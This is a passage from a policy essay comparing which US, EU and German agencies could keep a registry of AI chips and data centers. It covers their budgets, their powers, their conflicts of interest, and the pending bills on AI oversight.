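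By November 2026, others had started trying to account for Megaspeed's chips. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of them. Malaysia began checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had sent its imports on to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

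Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack at a Chinese data center to the server maker Gigabyte, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. Gigabyte replied that the rack was a licensed sample sent to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how it reached China. If Gigabyte is right, the license recorded the rack's intended destination but did not show that the rack had left Malaysia.

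### A small bureau with a large remit

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. It has between 500 and 600 employees, fewer than Britain's nuclear regulator. BIS staff handle controls on machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and much else besides AI chips. In early 2025 BIS had one export control officer in Singapore to cover all of Southeast Asia, where one company, Megaspeed, was buying billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

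Many smuggling cases are also small. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. BIS cannot send an agent after every shipment of that size, but a registry could flag a buyer whose chips never appear at a declared site.

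A domestic register of the largest clusters would be a modest addition to this work. If it covered 15 companies, as BIS expected in 2024, a few dozen people could probably run it. But if it covered thousands of owners and required regular visits, BIS's managers would have to choose between counting chips in Virginia and chasing smugglers in Malaysia. They would usually choose the smugglers, because arrests get more news coverage than accurate inventories. Congress could limit this problem by giving the registry a separate budget that BIS could not spend on investigations.

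### The seller, the licensor and the tax collector

The Commerce Department openly promotes the chip business. In July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to software. Its International Trade Administration already helped American companies sell abroad. Another office, created in March 2025, helps people who invest more than $1 billion in the United States deal with federal regulations, and large data centers easily qualify. In August 2025 the department also took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, which makes AI chips, so if it kept the registry it would be counting the products of a company it partly owned.

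The government has also taken a financial interest in licensed sales to China. In April 2025, BIS began requiring a license for exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. By August, the administration had agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It later approved sales of the more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers, subject to what Tom's Hardware describes as a 25 percent import duty. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under this policy. Assuming a price of $30,000 each, the duty would total $300 million, more than BIS's annual budget.

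The money does not go to BIS, and its effect on a registry is mixed. Smugglers pay no duty, so a government that wants revenue has a reason to catch them. But it has less reason to scrutinize approved customers, because evidence that one had passed chips to the Chinese military would put the revenue at risk. A keeper inside Commerce might therefore be strict with unknown traders in Malaysia but much too lenient with large, licensed buyers.

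Within the United States there is no duty to protect, and a missing cluster would probably embarrass its owner more than the department. But a secretary who has announced a $10 billion data center would not welcome a registry report that a fifth of its declared chips are missing. The head of BIS reports directly to the secretary and could delay the report by ordering repeated recounts.

### The case for BIS

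Supporters of BIS can fairly say that no other American agency would start better equipped to keep a registry. It has license files, technical staff who classify chips, and a working measure of chip performance. Its special agents can make arrests and carry out search warrants. It routinely handles companies' secrets in license applications, industry surveys and chemical weapons declarations. A new body would need years to build all this, and chip holdings could grow several times over in the meantime.

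BIS has also hurt the industry that its department promotes. Its 2022 and 2023 rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and its November 2026 rule made several of Nvidia's growing markets harder to serve. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. The timing suggests that BIS acts faster under press scrutiny.

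The government defends its record by citing prosecutions. According to the joint statement, the Trump administration has charged 17 defendants in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, and Commerce's export penalties have risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden years. A few large settlements could account for much of that rise. The cases are still good evidence that BIS and the Justice Department can catch smugglers. They are weaker evidence of how many got away, because knowing that requires a count of the chips.

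Enforcement experience may also be a handicap. A company that has misplaced 40 chips is more likely to admit it to an accountant than to a bureau with armed agents. BIS could put the registry in a separate office and let its agents see an entry only when they had specific evidence of smuggling. But the same under secretary would still run both, just as the Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners oversaw both the promotion and the regulation of nuclear power.

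BIS's data and agents would be just as useful to a keeper outside Commerce if the law required BIS to hand over its license records and investigate discrepancies that the keeper referred to it. The keeper would still have to recruit its own chip specialists, perhaps by taking over some of BIS's. The time this would take is the best argument for letting BIS start the register. Congress could let BIS run it for two years, with a fixed date for the transfer and an outside auditor who can see every entry from the first day.

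## AI safety institutes and the offices proposed in American bills

Congress could also give a compute registry to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which studies and tests AI models and, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. Its staff probably understand AI training better than those of any other civilian office in the American government. However, CAISI has no statute establishing it, no police powers, no power to make companies answer questions and, since July 2026, no permanent head. Several bills would create a stronger AI office, usually inside Commerce. Most of these bills concern models and their developers, and the only one that clearly required owners to report large computing clusters died in January 2025.

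### A testing center without a statute

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and mostly doesn't regulate. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the institute survived the change of administration with a new name and mission statement. Commerce dropped the word "safety" in June 2025 and made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for AI testing. It also told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so CAISI both tests AI companies' models and defends their interests abroad.

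CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, gives the developers feedback and evaluates foreign models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out these duties and neither developers nor other agencies have to listen to CAISI. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, kept testing voluntary. It invites companies to hand over their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

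Companies may still feel they have little choice. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. But this pressure comes from the White House and the Commerce Secretary. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision. A registry keeper could likewise produce an accurate count that nobody has to act on.

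### Three heads in one year

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center spends about $26 million a year, mostly on keeping accounts of nuclear material, so CAISI could not afford a registry on that scale even if it stopped testing models.

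CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The next head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Paul Christiano, who ran CAISI's AI safety work and had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, left at about the same time.

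CAISI also became less open. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that staff were reporting to the White House and that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

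Because no statute gives CAISI's head a fixed term or requires CAISI to publish anything, officials could make these changes without asking Congress. A registry statute should at least require the keeper to publish national totals on a fixed date each year. A president could still order the keeper not to publish them, but the missed date would be easy to notice.

### What model testers could add to a count

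CAISI's staff could spot declarations that make no technical sense. Suppose a developer has declared 50,000 H100s and releases a new model that it says took 90 days to train. From the model's size and training data, CAISI estimates that training took 5 × 10^26 operations. Each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40 percent of its peak speed, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

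chips needed = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 160,000

The developer must have either rented about 110,000 chips or failed to declare them. Even if the estimate of operations is double the true figure, training would still have taken about 80,000 chips. This method would never find 40 missing chips, but it could reveal an undeclared cluster that the registry's keeper did not know to inspect. CAISI's staff would also be well placed to say when a new chip or training method has made the reporting threshold out of date.

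Developers' trust is another advantage. Companies that let CAISI test unreleased models have shown it something more sensitive than a list of serial numbers. But they trust CAISI partly because it can't punish them. If the same office could fine a developer for a false declaration, the developer's lawyers would want to check everything its engineers told the testers, and the tests would probably get worse. The testers might also be lenient about an inaccurate count to get early access to the next model.

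Many chip owners, such as dealers and cloud companies that train no models, have no relationship with CAISI. If registration were voluntary, reputable developers would probably sign up and smugglers would not, so the registry would leave out the people its keeper most needed to know about.

CAISI has no data center inspectors either. Congress could give it some, and has already given NIST a power of entry in another field. A 2002 law, passed after the World Trade Center collapsed, lets NIST's teams enter the site of a serious building failure and demand records. However, those teams investigate why a building failed and do not decide who was at fault, while a registry inspector may have to decide whether a company lied.

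CAISI would make a better adviser than keeper. The statute could assign the registry to another body, which would collect declarations and visit sites, and require that body to consult CAISI on which chips count and on implausible declarations. The keeper would then need to hire fewer chip engineers, and CAISI's testers would not have to fine the companies whose models they test.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

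Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also began in 2023 with "safety" in its name. Transformer reports that it has nearly $90 million in funding, almost six times as much as CAISI, and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Money and access to ministers seem to have made it influential without such powers. This is weak evidence that a voluntary registry would work, because a developer benefits when a tester finds a flaw before hackers do, but gains little when an inspector finds that 40 of its chips are missing. If Ofcom kept a British compute registry, AISI could advise it on thresholds.

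### The 2024 bill that would have listed clusters

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) came closest to a compute registry. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it in December 2024 with a bipartisan group of four other senators. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and required every owner of a "covered data center" to report the facility to that office.

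The Senate bill covered a data center if the machines at one location could together perform 10^20 operations per second, the figure BIS had proposed three months earlier. A site that size, with about 100,000 H100s, would draw about 140 megawatts. The bill mentioned fast links between machines but, unlike BIS's proposal, does not seem to have required them, so it would probably also have covered a site that only ran finished models.

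The owner had to report only the site's location and the owner's name. The bill did not require the number or type of chips, the operator or any transfers. It did not require updates either, although the Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. The new office would have had a list of very large buildings, but no way to tell whether one held 100,000 chips or 400,000.

The rules for sellers would have gone a little further, requiring chip sellers and cloud companies to record the name, ultimate owner and location of each foreign customer. The companies would have kept most of this information themselves, reporting to the office on their compliance and on customers who might threaten national security. The rules would not have covered sales between two American companies, which are also the sales BIS cannot see.

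The office would have been led by an under secretary with national security experience, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The bill would have authorized $50 million and required eight agencies, including BIS and the National Security Agency (NSA), to lend the office at least one employee each for a year or more.

The office could also have hired, paid and dismissed up to 50 people without regard to the civil service laws, so it could have paid engineers more than the ordinary federal maximum of just under $200,000. But an inspector who can be dismissed for reporting an awkward gap might not report it. A registry statute that relaxes the pay rules should keep the normal protections against dismissal.

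The bill's fines were much larger than those under the Defense Production Act. Anyone who violated the bill's requirements, including a data center owner who failed to report, could have owed up to $1 million a day. Over a year, that is $365 million, or about 9 percent of the cost of a $4 billion cluster. But the bill gave the office no right to enter a data center, so the office would have had to detect false reports from outside.

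A developer whose model the office had blocked could have appealed to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary, whose department promotes American business, would therefore have had the final decision within the executive branch. The bill also called for American industry to keep its advantage over foreign adversaries. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

### From $100 million to one line

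In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would have written CAISI into law and had it certify private auditors to check AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI would have left NIST but stayed in the Commerce Department, with a director appointed by the Secretary.

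The draft authorized $100 million a year for three years, more than six times CAISI's current funding. It also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the standard federal scale and gave it fairly broad powers to charge fees. An authorization only permits Congress to provide money through a later appropriation, so CAISI might never have received the full amount.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a narrower bill in the House Science Committee, shows how hard it is to fund CAISI. Transformer reports that members wanted to bring the center's funding closer to $100 million, but a House rule limited them to $20 million. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would establish the center in law and keep it in NIST, but also calls for a study of whether to move it. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, because Commerce's duty to promote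 growth could conflict with safety.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version of their draft on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Their press release, available on Capitol Releases, describes seven weeks of revisions after talks with interested groups. In the same release, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the act the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he says it has flaws.

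One flaw in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is how it provides for the office that would run the new system. The bill does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gives the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It creates that post in item 21 of its definitions, with the words "who shall be appointed by the Secretary." No section sets up an office, authorizes money for one or grants special hiring powers, and the bill gives only a narrow power to charge fees.

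The Under Secretary would have to prepare three sets of regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law, covering developers' safety plans, the licensing of auditors and the kinds of changes to a model or plan that trigger new duties. The Under Secretary would also license the auditors and receive incident reports. If the bill became law on February 1, 2027, the regulations would be due on July 31. Because federal agencies take about 100 days on average to hire someone, and the public needs time to comment on draft rules, the Secretary would probably have to borrow staff from CAISI or BIS, which have few to spare.

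Other under secretaries of Commerce need the Senate's consent. The sponsors may have omitted this requirement for the new Under Secretary by accident, since the June draft also let the Secretary appoint CAISI's director and the new bill gave most of the director's job to the Under Secretary. An official who can appoint someone can normally dismiss them unless the law provides otherwise, so the Under Secretary would depend on the head of a department that promotes industry. The June director would have had much the same problem, so the biggest losses between June and July were the money and the hiring powers. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Senate consent would probably make it harder to replace such an official, but not to dismiss one.

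### What FRONTIER would record

The July bill would create a public register of large AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would list companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A cloud company that had never trained such a model would not be on it, however many chips the company owned. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so the bill might miss dangerous models as developers learned to train them with less computing.

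The bill gives federal officials no right to enter a data center. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would instead hire a licensed private auditor, who could see their unedited records at any time. The auditors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on this every year.

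A compute registry could use licensed auditors to count chips, so its keeper would not have to hire hundreds of inspectors. But under FRONTIER the developer hires its own auditor, and an auditor who reports missing chips may not get the contract next year. The keeper should assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on the whole industry.

Breaking the reporting or auditing rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and defying an emergency order to suspend a model could cost $10 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce those rules themselves. This would help a registry, because a state could act on a false declaration if the Commerce Department chose not to.

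The table compares the offices in the 2024 bill and in the two versions that Obernolte and Trahan wrote together.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the records | New office in Commerce | CAISI, outside NIST but still in Commerce | Under Secretary in Commerce |
| What it would list | Very large data centers, by owner and location | Certified auditors | Large AI developers |
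| Who appoints the head | President, with Senate consent | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Money authorized | $50 million | $100 million a year for three years | None for the office |
| Fees | None | Fairly broad power | Narrow power |
| Pay and hiring | 50 staff outside civil service law | Higher pay for technical experts | No special rules |
| Who does the checking | The office, from test results that developers submit | Private auditors | Private auditors |

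The July bill is still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan announced a revision on November 19 and released a summary before the full text. Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

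It is unclear whether the revision fixed the office. Hashim and colleagues describe a new regulator in Commerce but do not mention its budget, pay rules or how its head is appointed. A fix would need a section that establishes the office, Senate consent for its head, funding close to the June figure and the power to hire engineers quickly. Even then, the office would regulate models and would need separate authority to record chips.

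### MONITOR and SAFE

Two stronger bills appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and, like FRONTIER, would rely on independent organizations to check developers. The new regulator in Commerce would need a list of approved models to run this system, but not a list of chips. Licensing models would probably not make data centers a closely regulated industry either, so inspectors would still need warrants.

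Three House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, are working on the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline in November that included civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. This is the closest the current bills come to a power of entry, but the evaluators would examine models, and the chips that trained them may be in another company's building several states away.

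SAFE would regulate models, but it could also create a need for a compute registry. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the "inputs" to development, the most obvious of which is computing. Suppose CAISI allowed a developer to double its computing each year, from 100,000 chips to 200,000, and the developer rented another 60,000 through a subsidiary. An evaluator in the developer's office might never learn about the rented chips. CAISI would need the cloud company's records, and a registry that listed both owners and operators would be the simplest way to get them.

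Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. A registry with the same delay would miss the first entry for every chip that a company bought in the meantime. A statute could require owners to keep sales and delivery records from the day it passes, even if they don't have to file them until later.

### Warner's registry of models

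Senator Mark Warner's bill gives the central role to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a company would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including the files needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer security advice, which the company would not have to follow.

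The bill also requires NIST to set up a registry of frontier models within 90 days. It defines these models by what they can do rather than by the computing used to train them. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would work out how to test for dangerous abilities. Its members would come from five parts of the government and from outside, including experts who work for AI developers, and could serve up to two three-year terms. A company could contest whether it had to register a model. Officials might well disagree about whether a model is dangerous enough to list, whereas two officials with the same serial numbers should agree on how many chips a company has.

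The bill's minimum fine of $100,000 a day applies to companies that fail to give the NSA access, but its penalty clause doesn't mention companies that only fail to register. A compute registry with the same gap would rely on owners to register voluntarily. It should have a fine for failing to file, separate from any penalty for how the owner uses the chips.

One advantage of having the NSA keep the registry is that its staff have the clearances to check secret military sites. But the NSA belongs to the Department of War, whose chips would be the hardest to verify. A foreign government would also be unlikely to trust a count from an agency that spies on it.

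Another Warner bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, comes closer to recording computing sites. According to King & Spalding, any data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts would have to report its electricity and water use to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the figures. At 700 H100s per megawatt, 25 megawatts would power about 17,500 chips, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about 40 hours. Owners would not have to report whether a site had any AI chips, but a registry keeper could compare a site's reported power use with the owner's declaration.

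That bill would also cancel confidentiality clauses that stop a company from making the required disclosures. A registry should copy this rule, since a landlord or power company may have promised to keep a tenant's details secret. The bill's enforcement is a weaker model. Knowingly false reports could cost $100,000 a day, but the draft does not name a federal agency to collect the fines, and states could choose whether to enforce the law themselves.

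### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would probably need a registry to enforce the pause, and it would have no duty to help the Commerce Department sell chips.

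A cabinet department would be a poor way to protect a registry from the President, who can dismiss the department's secretary at any time. The next administration might also want the Department of Artificial Intelligence to promote AI, which would give it the same conflict of interest as Commerce. Congress could reduce this risk by prohibiting the department from subsidizing or investing in AI companies. The department would still have to hire inspectors and chip engineers, and until it did, it would depend on Commerce for most of its knowledge of chips.

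## Energy agencies and the European data-centre registers

Governments can learn a lot about data centers from their electricity use, and an energy agency has less reason than a commerce department to care how many chips a company sells. The European Union has collected reports on this use since 2024, and Germany runs a national register that feeds into the EU's. But about two-thirds of the data centers thought to exist in the EU were missing from the first round of reporting, and the forms have no questions about AI chips.

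### What the EU database records

The EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023 to make data centers report their energy use. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators must report every year on any site whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. At roughly 700 H100s per megawatt, a site just below that threshold could hold about 350 of them. That is more than twenty times the number Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored site, and enough to perform 10^24 operations in under three months.

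The operator files a separate report for each location. It gives the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date, along with installed power, floor area, and yearly electricity and water use. A compute registry would need most of these fields too, but the form leaves out the number and type of chips.

The closest measure of computing is a performance score for servers, which operators can take from tables of ordinary processors. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by outside consultants, warns that this score may not capture servers built around GPUs, processors such as the H100. Operators also only have to score servers installed after the regulation took effect in June 2024, so they could leave out any H100s installed in 2023.

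The Commission can see every entry, while each national government can see only those for sites on its own territory. The public gets national and EU totals. The exemption for defense sites does not cover a commercial site with one military tenant, so that site's total includes the tenant's electricity.

### Who reported in the first round

Operators had until September 2024 to file their first reports, but some were still arriving in June 2025. By then the consultants had counted 770 data centers, and six countries had no usable reports.

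| Country | Estimated data centers | Reporting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The last column cannot be read as a compliance rate, because the estimates rely heavily on a voluntary online directory and, like the 770, include sites too small to have to report. No national government could give the consultants a full count of the data centers in its country. The Commission therefore cannot tell how many operators broke the law. The keeper of a compute registry would have the same problem if it relied on declarations alone. It needs a separate list to check them against, such as chip makers' sales records or grid companies' lists of large customers.

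Just over half of the reporting sites rent space to customers who bring their own servers, and the operators of these sites also had trouble reporting because they often have no right to the customers' data. A chip registry would avoid this problem by requiring the owners of the chips to report as well. The website also made reporting harder, and three-quarters of the 71 people who answered a workshop question called reporting difficult or fairly difficult.

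Some entries were badly wrong. The average site reported 17 megawatts of installed computing equipment, although the median was 1.3. About 94 percent of the 770 sites gave a usable figure, so the average implies a total of roughly 12.3 gigawatts. That is slightly more than the 12 gigawatts the whole EU had in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand*. Yet the power draw of the average site's equipment averaged only 1.8 megawatts. A few operators may well have entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts.

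The consultants judged about 77 percent of the sites reliable on their basic checks. They are also designing warnings for operators who enter implausible numbers, which would catch mistakes but not plausible lies. The EU might introduce some auditing after a review due by the end of 2028, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

### The industry's secrecy clause

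The regulation makes every figure about an individual data center confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced this clause to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Both proposed the same new article in early 2024, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its plan. Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause may break EU rules on access to environmental information. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to drop the clause.

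People close to the Commission told the reporters that the figures are secret because operators might stop reporting if the public could see them. But many operators have not reported even with the secrecy. A compute registry has a better reason to hide its entries from everyone but an outside auditor, since a public list of chip locations would help thieves and foreign militaries.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed a scheme that would publish ratings for individual sites. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the member states had two months to examine the proposal. Linklaters expects the first public labels by August 15, 2027, with grades from A to G for the efficient use of energy and water. The grades may also affect access to green finance and public contracts, which would give operators a reason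 to exaggerate their efficiency in figures that nobody audits. Operators would have the same reason to misreport to a compute registry if governments used its entries to allocate subsidies.

### Germany's register sits in its export control office

The federal energy efficiency agency, BfEE, keeps Germany's national data center register. BfEE is part of the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, BAFA, which is why DLA Piper (2024) names BfEE as the register's keeper while JD Supra names BAFA. BAFA belongs to the economy ministry, and it also licenses exports of sensitive goods and pays out energy grants. Germany has thus put a data center register and export licensing in one office, much as the American proposals would do at BIS.

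BAFA has not announced any sharing of data between its data-centre register and its export licensing, and sharing would achieve little today because the register does not show how many chips a site has. Export licenses cover sales of controlled goods to buyers outside the EU, and most sales within it, such as from Frankfurt to Paris, need no license. If the register did list chips, sharing would help officials check declarations, since a company that got a license to export 500 chips should have 500 fewer on its next declaration. But the EU's confidentiality clause leaves unclear whether one part of an office may show entries to another, so a registry law would have to allow it.

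Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires data centers with a connected load of at least 300 kilowatts to report by March 31 each year. Germany's high reporting rate may be partly due to its having its own law and register. But the act's maximum fine is €100,000, about the price of three advanced chips. BAFA makes spot checks under the act, but only of companies' energy management systems and savings plans. According to IHK's *Das neue EnEfG* (2023), a chamber of commerce guide, companies have four weeks to send the evidence. That is reasonable for finding a certificate, but a check on whether chips are still in their racks would have to be much faster.

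Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, could also have kept the register. The agency's *Aufbau eines Registers für Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025) describes how a project for the agency designed a data center register and built a prototype. The agency would have been less involved in promoting industry, but it would not have had export files.

The economy ministry's industry allies want a less strict law. The trade association Bitkom (2026) complains that Germany's rules for data centers go far beyond what the EU requires and conflict with the government's own digital goals, although it accepts that the reporting duty comes from the EU. A draft from April 2026 would raise the threshold to 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, a change the data center association GDA (2026) welcomes. In the first round of reporting, 57 German sites reported less than that. Leaving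 them out would hardly change the country's energy statistics, but together they could hold up to 20,000 H100s.

### A different regulator for the AI Act

The German cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 that would make the Bundesnetzagentur the main supervisor of AI products under the EU's AI Act. The agency regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways, and it already keeps a register of Germany's power generators, with millions of entries that range from coal plants to rooftop solar panels. Grid companies check the entries, and an owner who fails to register can lose subsidy payments. For a compute registry, grid companies could similarly confirm each site's power supply, and owners who fail to register could lose any tax relief.

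The AI Act requires national supervisors to be independent and impartial. The independence of the Bundesnetzagentur, which belongs to the economy ministry's portfolio, has been in dispute before. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had wrongly let the government set rules on energy networks that EU law leaves to the regulator, and Germany later changed its energy law. Germany's AI bill would add an independent chamber inside the agency for sensitive uses such as policing and migration. Data protection authorities objected because they believe the AI Act gives that work to them.

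The bill's title combines market surveillance with the promotion of innovation, and the agency would have to help small companies as well as check them. Advice on paperwork does little harm, but a registry keeper that also had to attract AI companies to Germany would have the same conflict of interest as a commerce ministry.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They include:

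- **Article 91:** the Commission can demand documents and further information from a model's developer. The documents must include the computing used in training and how long training took.
- **Article 92:** the AI Office can evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code.
- **Article 93:** the Commission can tell a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

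The maximum fine for refusing is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But all three powers concern models and their providers. None lets an official enter a data center or demand a chip list from a cloud company that only rents out its hardware. If the Commission doubted a developer's reported training figures, it could probably ask which chips the developer used. With a registry, it could check whether the developer had access to that many chips.

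Article 75 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office the powers of a national product inspector when one company develops both a model and the product built on it. These powers include entering business premises. The office could use them to investigate a chatbot, but they would be a weak legal basis for counting every chip in a building.

The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, which also runs programs that fund AI computing sites. In 2025 the Commission set out to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, is meant to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. It would use the energy ratings to identify sustainable data centers.

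The Commission's energy department keeps the database, so the record-keepers and the promoters have different managers, but both answer to the same commissioners, who decide collectively, as the Atomic Energy Commission's members did. If 10,000 chips went missing from a gigafactory, the Commission would have to publish the shortfall at a site it had helped to fund. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, would be a more credible judge of the database's entries.

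### American energy surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency inside the US Department of Energy, has unusually good legal protection. Under a 1977 law, its head can collect and analyze information without approval from anyone else in the department, and can publish statistical reports without clearing their substance with other officials. The President can still dismiss the head. A registry keeper inside a larger department should have the same protection, so that a secretary could not delay an awkward count by withholding approval.

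The EIA's legal powers are also broad. It can require large energy users to report, and a 1974 law lets officials enter business premises to verify energy information, although under *Barlow's* they would still need consent or a warrant. The EIA could include a question about chip types in an energy survey, since chip types help explain consumption. Questions about serial numbers and resales would be much harder to justify.

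Legal challenges can easily derail such surveys. In early 2024 the EIA used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, who also run warehouses full of specialized chips, to report their electricity use. A mining company and an industry group sued, arguing that there was no emergency. A judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA agreed to destroy the answers and start again with public comment. In 2026 it began more cautiously with pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia.

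The EIA promises in some of its surveys not to use the answers against anyone. Like CAISI, it could lose companies' trust if it also had to keep a registry and pass evidence of missing chips to export investigators.

H.R. 9183, a bill in Congress, would require data centers above 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A site just below that limit could run about 35,000 H100s and perform 10^24 operations in 20 hours. The EPA has long inspected private sites, and many data centers need air-quality permits for their generators. But an environmental agency can also acquire a mission to promote an industry. In 2025 the EPA made turning the United States into the world's AI capital one of its five official priorities.

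### How many chips are in 100 megawatts?

A data center whose meter shows a draw of 100 megawatts could be full of ordinary servers, because most data center power has not gone to AI. MyBusinessFuture's *EnEfG and AI Power* puts Germany's AI-capable capacity at 530 megawatts of a national total of nearly 3,000, or about 18 percent.

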